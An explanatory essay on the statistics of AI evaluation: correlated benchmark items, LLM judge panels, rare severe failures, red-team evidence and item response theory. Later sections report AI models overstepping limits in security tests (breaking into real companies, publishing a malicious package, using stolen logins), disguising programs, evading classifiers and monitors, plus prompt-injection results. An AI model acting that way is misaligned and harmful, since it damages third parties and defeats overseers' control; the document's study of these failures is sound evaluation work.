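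Evaluators can't always see the groups. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for them by converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined, the questions clustered more than random points would. They then estimated groups and success rates together for four sets of security attacks on two small models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

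The correction also changes the average. On one set of attacks, the plain success rates were 31% for Mamba-2.8B and 21% for Pythia-2.8B, while the corrected rates were 26% and 24%. Most of the gap disappeared because the method gives every group the same weight, however many prompts it contains. Whether this is better depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Equal weights make sense if the benchmark just happens to include many versions of one attack. If attackers would use those versions as often as they appear in the benchmark, the plain average makes sense. The corrected interval for Mamba, 24% to 28%, is also narrower than the plain one, 22% to 40%, because it doesn't account for the chance that a new benchmark would contain different groups.

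### Ten coin flips

A better error bar can't recover information the evaluator never collected. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast ten flips of a coin. Ann thinks the coin is fair and the flips are independent. Ben thinks the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on every flip, so any score that marks each flip separately and adds up the marks gives them the same total, however the coin lands.

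Suppose all ten flips land heads. Ann gave this sequence a probability of 1/1,024, and Ben gave it 1/2. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the outcome, so the joint loss is 10 ln 2 = 6.93 for Ann and ln 2 = 0.69 for Ben. If one flip had differed from the rest, Ann's loss would still be 6.93, but Ben's would be infinite. Ann and Ben each lose 6.93 whatever the outcome if each flip is scored separately and the losses are added.

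*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) uses a similar example to show why this matters for decisions. Suppose you want as many heads as possible and can choose before each flip between a fair coin and one that always lands the same way, though you don't know which way. The best strategy is to try the second coin first, keep it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin. Over ten flips this averages 7.25 heads, compared with 5 with the fair coin alone. Both coins have a 0.5 probability of heads on each flip considered separately, so you can't choose between them from those probabilities alone.

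Recommending films raises the same issue. In an example from Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), *From Predictions to Decisions*, a customer belongs to one of two equally likely types, and a service may recommend two of four films. One film is almost certain to please the first type and disappoint the second, and another does the reverse. Each of the other two films pleases one type with probability 0.73 and the other type with probability 0.5. Individually, these two are better choices because each has a 62% chance of pleasing the customer, compared with 50% for each of the first two. But recommending both leaves a 13% chance that the customer likes neither, while recommending the first two almost certainly includes a film the customer likes.

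To test whether real systems differ in this way, Osband and colleagues trained seven kinds of neural network on simulated data. They measured each network's excess loss, which is how much higher its log loss was than that of a forecaster who knew the process behind the data. On single predictions the networks were nearly equal, with accuracies from 79.0% to 79.6% and excess losses from 0.122 to 0.130. On ten predictions scored jointly, the excess losses ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. Adding a random function to each member of a group of networks changed the single-prediction loss only from 0.128 to 0.129 but cut the joint loss from 1.356 to 1.015. In a task that required a sequence of decisions, success was closely related to the joint scores but not significantly related to the single-prediction scores. The simulated problems were very simple, though Osband and colleagues say later work found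 the same pattern on standard datasets.

Joint predictions help because they separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) points out that an ordinary network may answer 50–50 because a question is truly ambiguous or because the network has seen too little data. Learning one answer would change the next prediction only in the second case. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses joint predictions to choose batches of molecules to test, since it would be wasteful to pick ten that will all fail if one assumption is wrong.

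Many users don't need this. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) argues that the right kind of prediction depends on the application, and that people more often want separate predictions. That is surely true of someone who asks a chatbot a single question.

It is also possible to recover the joint log score by adding. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

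−ln P(y₁, …, yₙ) = −ln P(y₁) − ln P(y₂ given y₁) − … − ln P(yₙ given y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Ben loses 0.69 on the first flip and nothing on the other nine, because after one flip he is certain of the rest. Ann loses 0.69 every time. So if the evaluator reveals each result before asking for the next forecast, she can score the forecasts one at a time and still tell Ann and Ben apart. The objection is therefore to the choice of items, and adding is harmless once the items are right. (The Brier score has no such identity, so this reply is specific to the log score.)

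Most benchmarks do not collect such forecasts, since models answer the questions in separate conversations and never see the results. An evaluator who reveals results must also choose an order and wait for the model to update. Wen and colleagues prove that an agent that updates step by step from a stream of data must retain much of the joint information, even if the evaluator scores only its individual predictions.

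### Asking one model many times

Repeating a question also produces more answers, but those answers are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between them, m answers give as much information as m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones, which can't exceed 1/ρ however large m gets.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference, ten times per answer. In the part of their data where half the answers were right and half were wrong, the correlation between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A common statistical method for estimating error rates without an answer key assumes that such judgments are independent. It underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 settings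 tested.

The limit exists because repetition removes only the part of an error that varies between attempts. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the two parts on problems that ask for rough estimates of quantities. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models and expressed errors in powers of ten. Let μ² be the square of a model's overall bias, A the variance of its average error from question to question, and B the variance of its answers to the same question. The expected squared error of the average of N answers is then

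μ² + A + B/N

Averaging more answers shrinks only the last term. For the typical model, A was 90.6% of A + B, and averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7%. If the errors on each question had centred on zero, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no correlation between the errors of different copies of a model after accounting for the question's average error. The copies' answers varied independently around the same wrong value. Letting the copies discuss their answers for three rounds cut the spread within a team by 93% but did not change the shared error. Agreement after a debate is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

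### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using different models should help if each makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on the HELM leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after adjusting for company and architecture.

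Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option accounts for 75% of mistakes on a question, and the other two account for 15% and 10%. Two models that err independently will then agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² ≈ 0.60). The average of 60% could therefore come from well-designed wrong options, without any similarity in how the models reason or what text they learned from. The higher agreement within companies is better evidence of common causes.

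When a language model grades other models, the mistakes it shares with them distort the scores. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the judge compared each model's answer with its own. It gave credit for wrong answers that it would have given itself, and so overrated models less accurate than it was, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it could not give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong. Adding more items doesn't remove these errors, because they are in the item scores themselves. Shared mistakes also matter outside testing. In a hiring simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms, even though each firm used a randomly chosen model.

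Correlated errors make it easier to tell which of two models is better, although they make combining the models less useful. When two models take the same test, questions that are hard for both lower both scores and largely cancel out of the difference. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the models answered separate sets of questions. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.)

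### Nine judges worth two votes

The usual argument for a panel is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. With three independent voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, or 89.6% when p is 80%. If the three always vote the same way, the majority's chance of being right stays at 80%.

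*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) fills in the cases between these extremes. It assumes that each question has its own chance of a right answer, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The majority's accuracy is then

p[p + ρ(1 − p)][3 − ρ − 2p(1 − ρ)] / (1 + ρ)

If three voters are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.4 between their errors lowers the accuracy of their majority vote from 89.6% to 82.5%. In the paper's own data, which are trading signals from language models, the correlation is 0.96. The majority of three was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single voter, compared with the 64.9% expected if errors were independent.

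Panels of language models now often grade other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on four datasets. Three of the datasets concern inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer is the majority view of 100 people. The fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better. On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The last column below shows how accurate the panel would have been if each judge had kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently.

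| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Adding judges with the same average correlation of 0.391 could never make the panel worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points.

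Effective votes measure how much the share of votes varies, but they don't fully determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three voters are each right 80% of the time and no two have correlated errors. All three might be right on 48% of questions, exactly two on another 48%, and none on the remaining 4%, so the majority is right on 96%. With the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations, the majority could be right on as few as 88%. Evaluators should therefore report the panel's measured accuracy as well as its effective votes.

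A panel with few effective votes can still be the best choice. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to label products for online shops, estimates that its 21 combinations of model and prompt are worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any of its individual judges. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most similar pairs of judges in that study each combined models from different companies.

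Comparing a panel with its best member is also a demanding test, because finding the best member requires an answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the majority beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model to trust.

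Manrique and colleagues found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concluded that the models collectively knew the answers but that voting could not recover them. This is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Why accuracy alone doesn't make a good panel member

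A third voter affects a majority vote only when the first two disagree. Suppose models A and B are each right on 80 of 100 questions. They are both right on 70, both wrong on 10, and disagree on the other 20. Either of two other models could be the third voter.

| | Right where A and B are right (70) | Right where both are wrong (10) | Right where they split (20) | Right alone | Panel right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
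| Model C | 70 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 80 |
| Model D | 52 | 0 | 18 | 70 | 88 |

C is far more accurate than D, but the panel with C does no better than A alone. D raises the panel's accuracy by eight points because it is right on questions where A and B disagree. Alongside two different models, C might be the better choice. A panel's accuracy is still a sum over questions if each item includes every member's answer, but it isn't a sum of fixed contributions from each member. To calculate it, an evaluator needs the members' answers to individual questions, which a leaderboard of average scores doesn't provide.

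Kohli's judges show the same effect on a smaller scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 67.6% of the MNLI items and Llama 4 Scout on 66.8%. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, while removing Scout lowered it, because Gemini's errors closely matched those of other judges. The 1.3-point gain is barely distinguishable from zero and was the largest of nine such comparisons, so it may overstate the effect. Picking the most accurate judge from each of the seven families didn't help, since it left 1.93 effective votes.

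The right voting rule also depends on which errors the members share. Suppose five models review code, and each approves faulty code 20% of the time and rejects good code 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring all five to approve lets through only 0.03% of faulty code but rejects 23% of good code. If they all miss the same faults but reject good code independently, the rule still rejects 23% of good code and lets through 20% of faulty code. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) therefore allows for different correlations on good and bad cases. It uses votes from 28 models on four tasks to choose how many approvals to require when false acceptances and false rejections do different amounts of harm.

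### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Errors can coincide even when no model has influenced or resembled another. Suppose three quarters of the questions are easy and the rest are hard. Each of nine judges has a 90% chance of being right on an easy question and a 20% chance on a hard one, and they vote independently on any given question. Each judge is right 72.5% of the time overall. The majority is right about 75% of the time, because it is right on nearly all of the easy questions but only 2% of the hard ones. If the judges' errors were independent across the whole set of questions, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The effective number of votes is 1.9. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore produce results very close to Kohli's.

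Kohli tried to allow for this by grouping items according to how much the human annotators disagreed about them. On MNLI, difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. But human disagreement doesn't capture questions that are easy for people and hard for models. The results therefore rule out difficulty for people as the main explanation, but the models may still share weaknesses of their own. Kohli's estimate that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes supports the same conclusion, although it covers ten annotators instead of nine and assumes they are interchangeable.

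This distinction makes little difference to someone using the panel, because the majority is wrong on the hard questions either way. But it matters for improving the panel, because if models share weaknesses that people don't have, adding a person may help more than adding a tenth model.

Mistakes in the answer key make models appear to share errors when they have all answered correctly. These mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and two models make independent mistakes. If each model knows the true answer 95% of the time, both will be marked wrong for giving the true answer on 4.5% of all questions, while both will be wrong where the key is right on only 0.2%. If each knows it 60% of the time, the figures are 1.8% and 15%. A faulty key could therefore explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make more similar errors.

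Labelling errors probably don't explain most of the correlation in the other studies. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible labelling errors, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. Kohli found that the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, which are the items whose labels are least in doubt.

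Faulty questions are common among those that nearly every model misses. Of the ten hardest questions about Colombian law, two referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, one depended on a disputed doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Others exposed real weaknesses in the models, such as a reluctance to choose "none of the above". Manrique and colleagues could tell the faulty questions from the others only by reading them.

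## Rare severe failures and the limits of averaging

An AI agent that completes 999 of 1,000 tasks and wipes a customer's database on the other scores 99.9% on average. In an average, good results on some items make up for bad results on others, which is called compensation. Compensation does no harm when the user would accept the same trade. A company might accept one unsent email in exchange for a faster report, for example. But 999 completed tasks don't make up for a lost database. And if each task is marked only as done or not done, the lost database lowers the score by the same amount as an unsent email.

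### Ways to limit compensation

Suppose three agents attempt the same 900 office tasks and 100 server-maintenance tasks. Each task ends in success, a harmless failure or a disaster.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed, of 900 | 900 | 880 | 900 |
| Server tasks completed, of 100 | 99 | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless failures | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Disasters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
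| Plain average | 99.9% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Average if a disaster scores −100 | 89.9% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Worst single result | disaster | harmless failure | harmless failure |
| Lower of the two group averages | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| Rank if any disaster disqualifies | disqualified | 1 | 2 |

An evaluator can still sum over items but weight failures by severity. If a success earns 1 point, a harmless failure earns 0 and a disaster loses W, agent A totals 999 − W, which is less than B's 970 when W exceeds 29. Enough extra successes could still offset a disaster, but the evaluator now states how many by choosing W.

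Scoring each agent by its worst result puts A last. But it also gives B and C the same score, and an agent that failed every task harmlessly would match them. An agent that wiped a hundred databases would score the same as A.

Scoring by the worst group ranks A first, because one disaster barely changes an average over 100 server tasks. This method works well for finding weaknesses concentrated in one kind of task or user, such as C's trouble with servers, but it catches A's disaster only if the evaluator also weights failures by severity. With W at 100, A's server average drops from 99% to −1%.

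The remaining option is a limit that no other result can offset, such as disqualifying any agent that causes a disaster. On a test of fixed length, a similar rule can still be written as a sum. If W is 1,000, one more disaster subtracts more than all the successes in the test could add, so the sum ranks agents first by how few disasters they cause and then by their successes. Outright disqualification can't be written as a sum, because a second disaster has no further effect on an agent that the first has already disqualified.

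Disqualification also depends heavily on luck and on the length of the test. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster on every task has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without one, and almost no chance of getting through 10,000. Pass^k likewise becomes stricter with more attempts. An agent that declines every task always passes, so the evaluator still needs to score useful work.

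### When a large weight is enough

The best argument for adding is that the costs of failures add up for whoever pays them. Suppose a harmless failure costs a company $10 and a disaster costs $100,000. If the rates in the table hold in deployment, failures will cost an average of $100 per task with agent A, 30 cents with B and 40 cents with C. When the costs of separate acts add, the expected total is the sum of each act's probability times its cost, whether or not the acts are independent, so a sum can account for severe acts just by giving them large weights.

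An absolute limit, under which no benefit can justify any chance of disaster, would forbid every useful agent, because each has some chance of causing one. Someone who instead accepts a risk of one in a million accepts that benefits can justify some risk, which is what a finite weight on disasters expresses.

The weight given to a failure has to reflect the damage done as well as the kind of act. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling the model its best-aligned to date, meaning that it behaved most nearly as intended. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If misbehaviour becomes half as frequent but three times as damaging, expected harm rises by 50%, while a score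 that counts incidents improves.

### A thousand copies of one agent

The defence doesn't hold when the total harm from several failures differs from the sum of their individual harms. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of an agent, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly on a given day. The expected number of failures is one per day, however the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more copies fail on the same day is about one in ten million. If the copies always fail together, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that all thousand fail.

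The table shows the expected daily harm for three ways in which harm could depend on the number of failures, N.

| Harm | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to N² | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1 if any copy fails, otherwise 0 | 0.63 | 0.001 |

If every failure does the same harm, expected harm is the same whether failures happen together or separately, and the average failure rate is enough to calculate it. If harm grows faster than the number of failures, simultaneous failures are worse. For example, engineers might restore one server in a day but not a thousand. But if the first failure does all the damage, as when an agent leaks a secret, simultaneous failures are better because they leave far more days without any failure.

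The copies could realistically fail together because they are the same model. A software update or a message that reaches all of them could trigger the same mistake in each. Testing copies separately on typical days would give a failure rate of 0.001 whether they fail together or independently. An evaluator could treat the whole fleet as one item and score the total harm from its failures, but each day would then provide one observation instead of a thousand. Giving many copies the same unusual input and counting how many fail would probably be more practical.

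### What a test with no failures can show

A severity weight multiplies a failure rate, which is hard to measure when failures are rare. If disasters happen once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the weighted total is the same whether a disaster subtracts a hundred points or a million.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the question is whether a model gives harmful answers at rate p or at half that rate. If the prompts are independent, the probability of n clean answers at the higher rate, divided by the probability at the lower rate, is

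[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio near 1 means the result is almost equally likely under either rate, so the result is weak evidence. The table applies the formula to 520 clean answers, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The third column assumes the reader initially thought the two rates equally likely.

| Rates compared | Ratio | New probability of the higher rate | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 1/10 |
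|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

The same 520 answers are strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur requires a ratio of 1/100. That takes 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Severe harms therefore need a larger test as well as a larger weight, and they are often rare, which increases the required test size further.

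A single harmful answer can be weak evidence about the rate of harmful answers. Seeing one in 520 answers is about 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%. But it favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because at 1% we would expect about five. A single harmful answer is much stronger evidence that the model can produce such an answer at all. If others can reproduce it, it nearly settles that question, which even a large number of clean answers may leave open.

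Better items can help more than additional ones. In an illustration by Kaur, a team of attackers has a 90% chance of getting harmful output from an unsafe model and a 10% chance of getting it from a safe one. If the team gets none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the team had an 85% chance of success against a safe model, getting no harmful output would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its success rate against a safe model.

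Adding is not to blame for any of this. When prompts are independent and have the same harm rate, the number of harmful answers contains everything the test can show about that rate. (Correlated prompts provide less evidence, for the reasons behind the design effect.)

### Forecasting from near misses

Two models can both give no harmful answers in a test even though one is much more likely to give them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance is above zero even for a prompt the model almost always refuses. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

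The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm shrinks in magnitude by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so it should halve again to 2 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and to 1 for the worst of 100,000. That prompt would produce the behaviour one time in ten, even though the worst prompt in the test did so only one time in 10,000.

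The researchers tested the method on four models, using 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method fits a bell-shaped curve to the scores of all the requests. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time because the curve mostly reflects typical requests, which are a poor guide to the worst ones.

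Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one severe failure can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing one, it is 86%. Like the geometric mean, this probability ranks models exactly as a sum of logarithms would, so a sum over items can capture the risk. But the sum requires each prompt's failure probability, which a test with no failures doesn't provide. A mark of "harmless" doesn't distinguish a one in a hundred chance of failure from one in a billion, so each item needs a more detailed score.

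The method assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt to each model and people find new uses for it. The forecasts depend on only the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of requests.

### How system cards report severe behaviour

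Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports severe behaviour both as rates and as individual cases. The model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally. In one of the cases it describes, copies of the model that were accidentally sharing a workspace shut down each other's programs and disguised their own.

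A rate of "less than 0.01%" is hard to use without the total number of completions. Among 100 million completions, it could mean any number of cases below 10,000. The individual descriptions show how bad a case can be, but not how many were that bad. A table giving the number of cases at each level of severity, along with the total number of completions monitored, would let readers apply their own weights.

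The failure rate also depends on the unit being counted. Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in eight of the scenarios, or 20%. The 0.45% figure is relevant to an attacker who gets one try, and the 20% figure to one who gets 200. Extra safeguards lowered the share of successful attempts to 0.41% but raised the number of affected scenarios to 11, though that increase could easily be chance.

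Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) follows the same pattern. It reports a rate below 0.01% for getting around safety classifiers and similar restrictions. It separately describes an incident in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic also now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because of what happened in its security tests.

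### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports a search of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information, the flag. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A later search found a seventh such run, from January.

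Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that system's login details to get into the company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

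The exercise's score would not have revealed any of this if it depended only on capturing the flag. Anthropic's September assessment describes how the runs ended. Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing another malicious package. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped when the system it was attacking no longer responded. An internal research model abandoned its attack after realizing the target was real, and an early version of Opus 4.6 used up its budget after accidentally making its assigned target unreachable. Judging by these endings, the runs would have counted as ordinary failures. If the stolen login details had led to the flag, the score would have gone up.

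The item scores did not record the harm, so combining them differently would not have helped. The worst flag score is zero, the same as for a model that gives up immediately, and a severity weight only works if some score records the harm.

Anthropic's broader behavioural tests looked for harm but gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The June card rated Mythos 5 as comparable overall to the earlier Opus 4.8, but also reported that it took reckless or destructive actions at a somewhat higher rate, so the overall comparison may have hidden a relevant difference. The choice of items probably mattered more, because Anthropic had never tested with a security exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

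Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 before release looks more like compensation, in which a gain in one area offsets a loss in another. One version's training included exercises designed to teach the model when to stop. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, though the trade seemed reasonable at the time because the loss looked small on the tests.

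Reading transcripts can catch harm that a flag score leaves out, but it also depends on a good item score. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 transcript. The program flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's written reasoning included, and about 50% without it. A rule that ends a session after one flagged turn would have worked better. The classifiers in Anthropic's public products follow this rule, and they flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main transcripts. Anthropic leaves them off during security tests because they flag so much of the intended work.

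Some of the failures were also related. In four of the seven runs, Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise and attacked the same real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. Treating these as four independent failures would overstate how much they reveal about the model's general failure rate.

The failure rate depends on which runs the evaluator counts. Six runs out of 141,006 is 0.004%, so if every other run had been perfect, the average score would have been 99.996%. But most runs didn't combine open internet access with an exercise the model couldn't solve as intended. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

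Neither 0.004% nor 82% is the chance of harm in ordinary use. The simulated tests used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that called its surroundings fake was right. To calculate expected harm, an evaluator must multiply the chance that such conditions arise, the chance that the model then acts harmfully, and the amount of harm that results. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions arise in actual use.

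## The total score as an estimate of ability

Anthropic's two sets of security exercises gave very different failure rates for the same model because they contained different tasks. The share of questions a model gets right likewise depends on which questions are in the test. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, therefore treat answers as evidence about an underlying ability. Their item response theory describes how the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and on properties of the question. In its simplest version, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability that the individual answers do, which is the best technical argument for an unweighted total.

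### Why the number right can be enough

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published this version in 1960. Each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. Suppose that the answers are independent once we fix the ability. Let xᵢ be 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the number right. The probability of the whole answer sheet is then

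Π e^(xᵢ(θ − bᵢ)) / (1 + e^(θ − bᵢ)) = e^(rθ) · e^(−Σxᵢbᵢ) / Π(1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

On the right-hand side, only the factor e^(rθ) contains both the ability and the answers, and it depends on the answers only through r. Two answer sheets with the same number right may differ in probability, but the ratio of their probabilities is the same at every ability. So once we know r, knowing which questions were right gives us no more information about θ. Statisticians call r a sufficient statistic for θ.

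If two questions have difficulties −1 and 1 in the Rasch model, a test-taker of any ability is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to get only the easy one right as to get only the hard one right. Getting only the hard one right is therefore surprising, but it isn't evidence of higher or lower ability than getting only the easy one right.

The most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals r. This estimate ranks people who took the same test exactly as the total does, but the gaps between their estimates differ from the gaps between their totals. If all questions are equally hard, going from 50% to 52% correct raises the estimate by 0.08, and going from 97% to 99% raises it by 1.12. An evaluator who knows the difficulties can also compare models that answered different questions, which raw totals don't allow.

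The implication also runs the other way. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, set out a proof that if the answers are independent given ability and the total is sufficient, the Rasch model must hold. Moving a right answer from one question to another leaves the total unchanged, so it can't change the evidence about ability. The log-odds of a right answer on any two questions must therefore differ by the same amount at every ability, and that is the Rasch model. Anyone who says that an average captures everything a benchmark reveals about ability is committed to this model. (Someone who only wants to know how many questions of this kind a model would get right isn't, since the average estimates that directly.)

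### When some questions should count for more

Some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination a as well as a difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Repeating the derivation replaces e^(rθ) with e^(θΣaᵢxᵢ), so the sufficient statistic is now the weighted sum Σaᵢxᵢ. A right answer to a question with a discrimination of 2 counts as much as four right answers to questions with a discrimination of 0.5. This score is still additive, so the objection to the plain total is that it weights every question equally.

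A question's difficulty has no effect on its weight. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that both got 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on hard questions, but it got the higher estimate because those questions also discriminated better.

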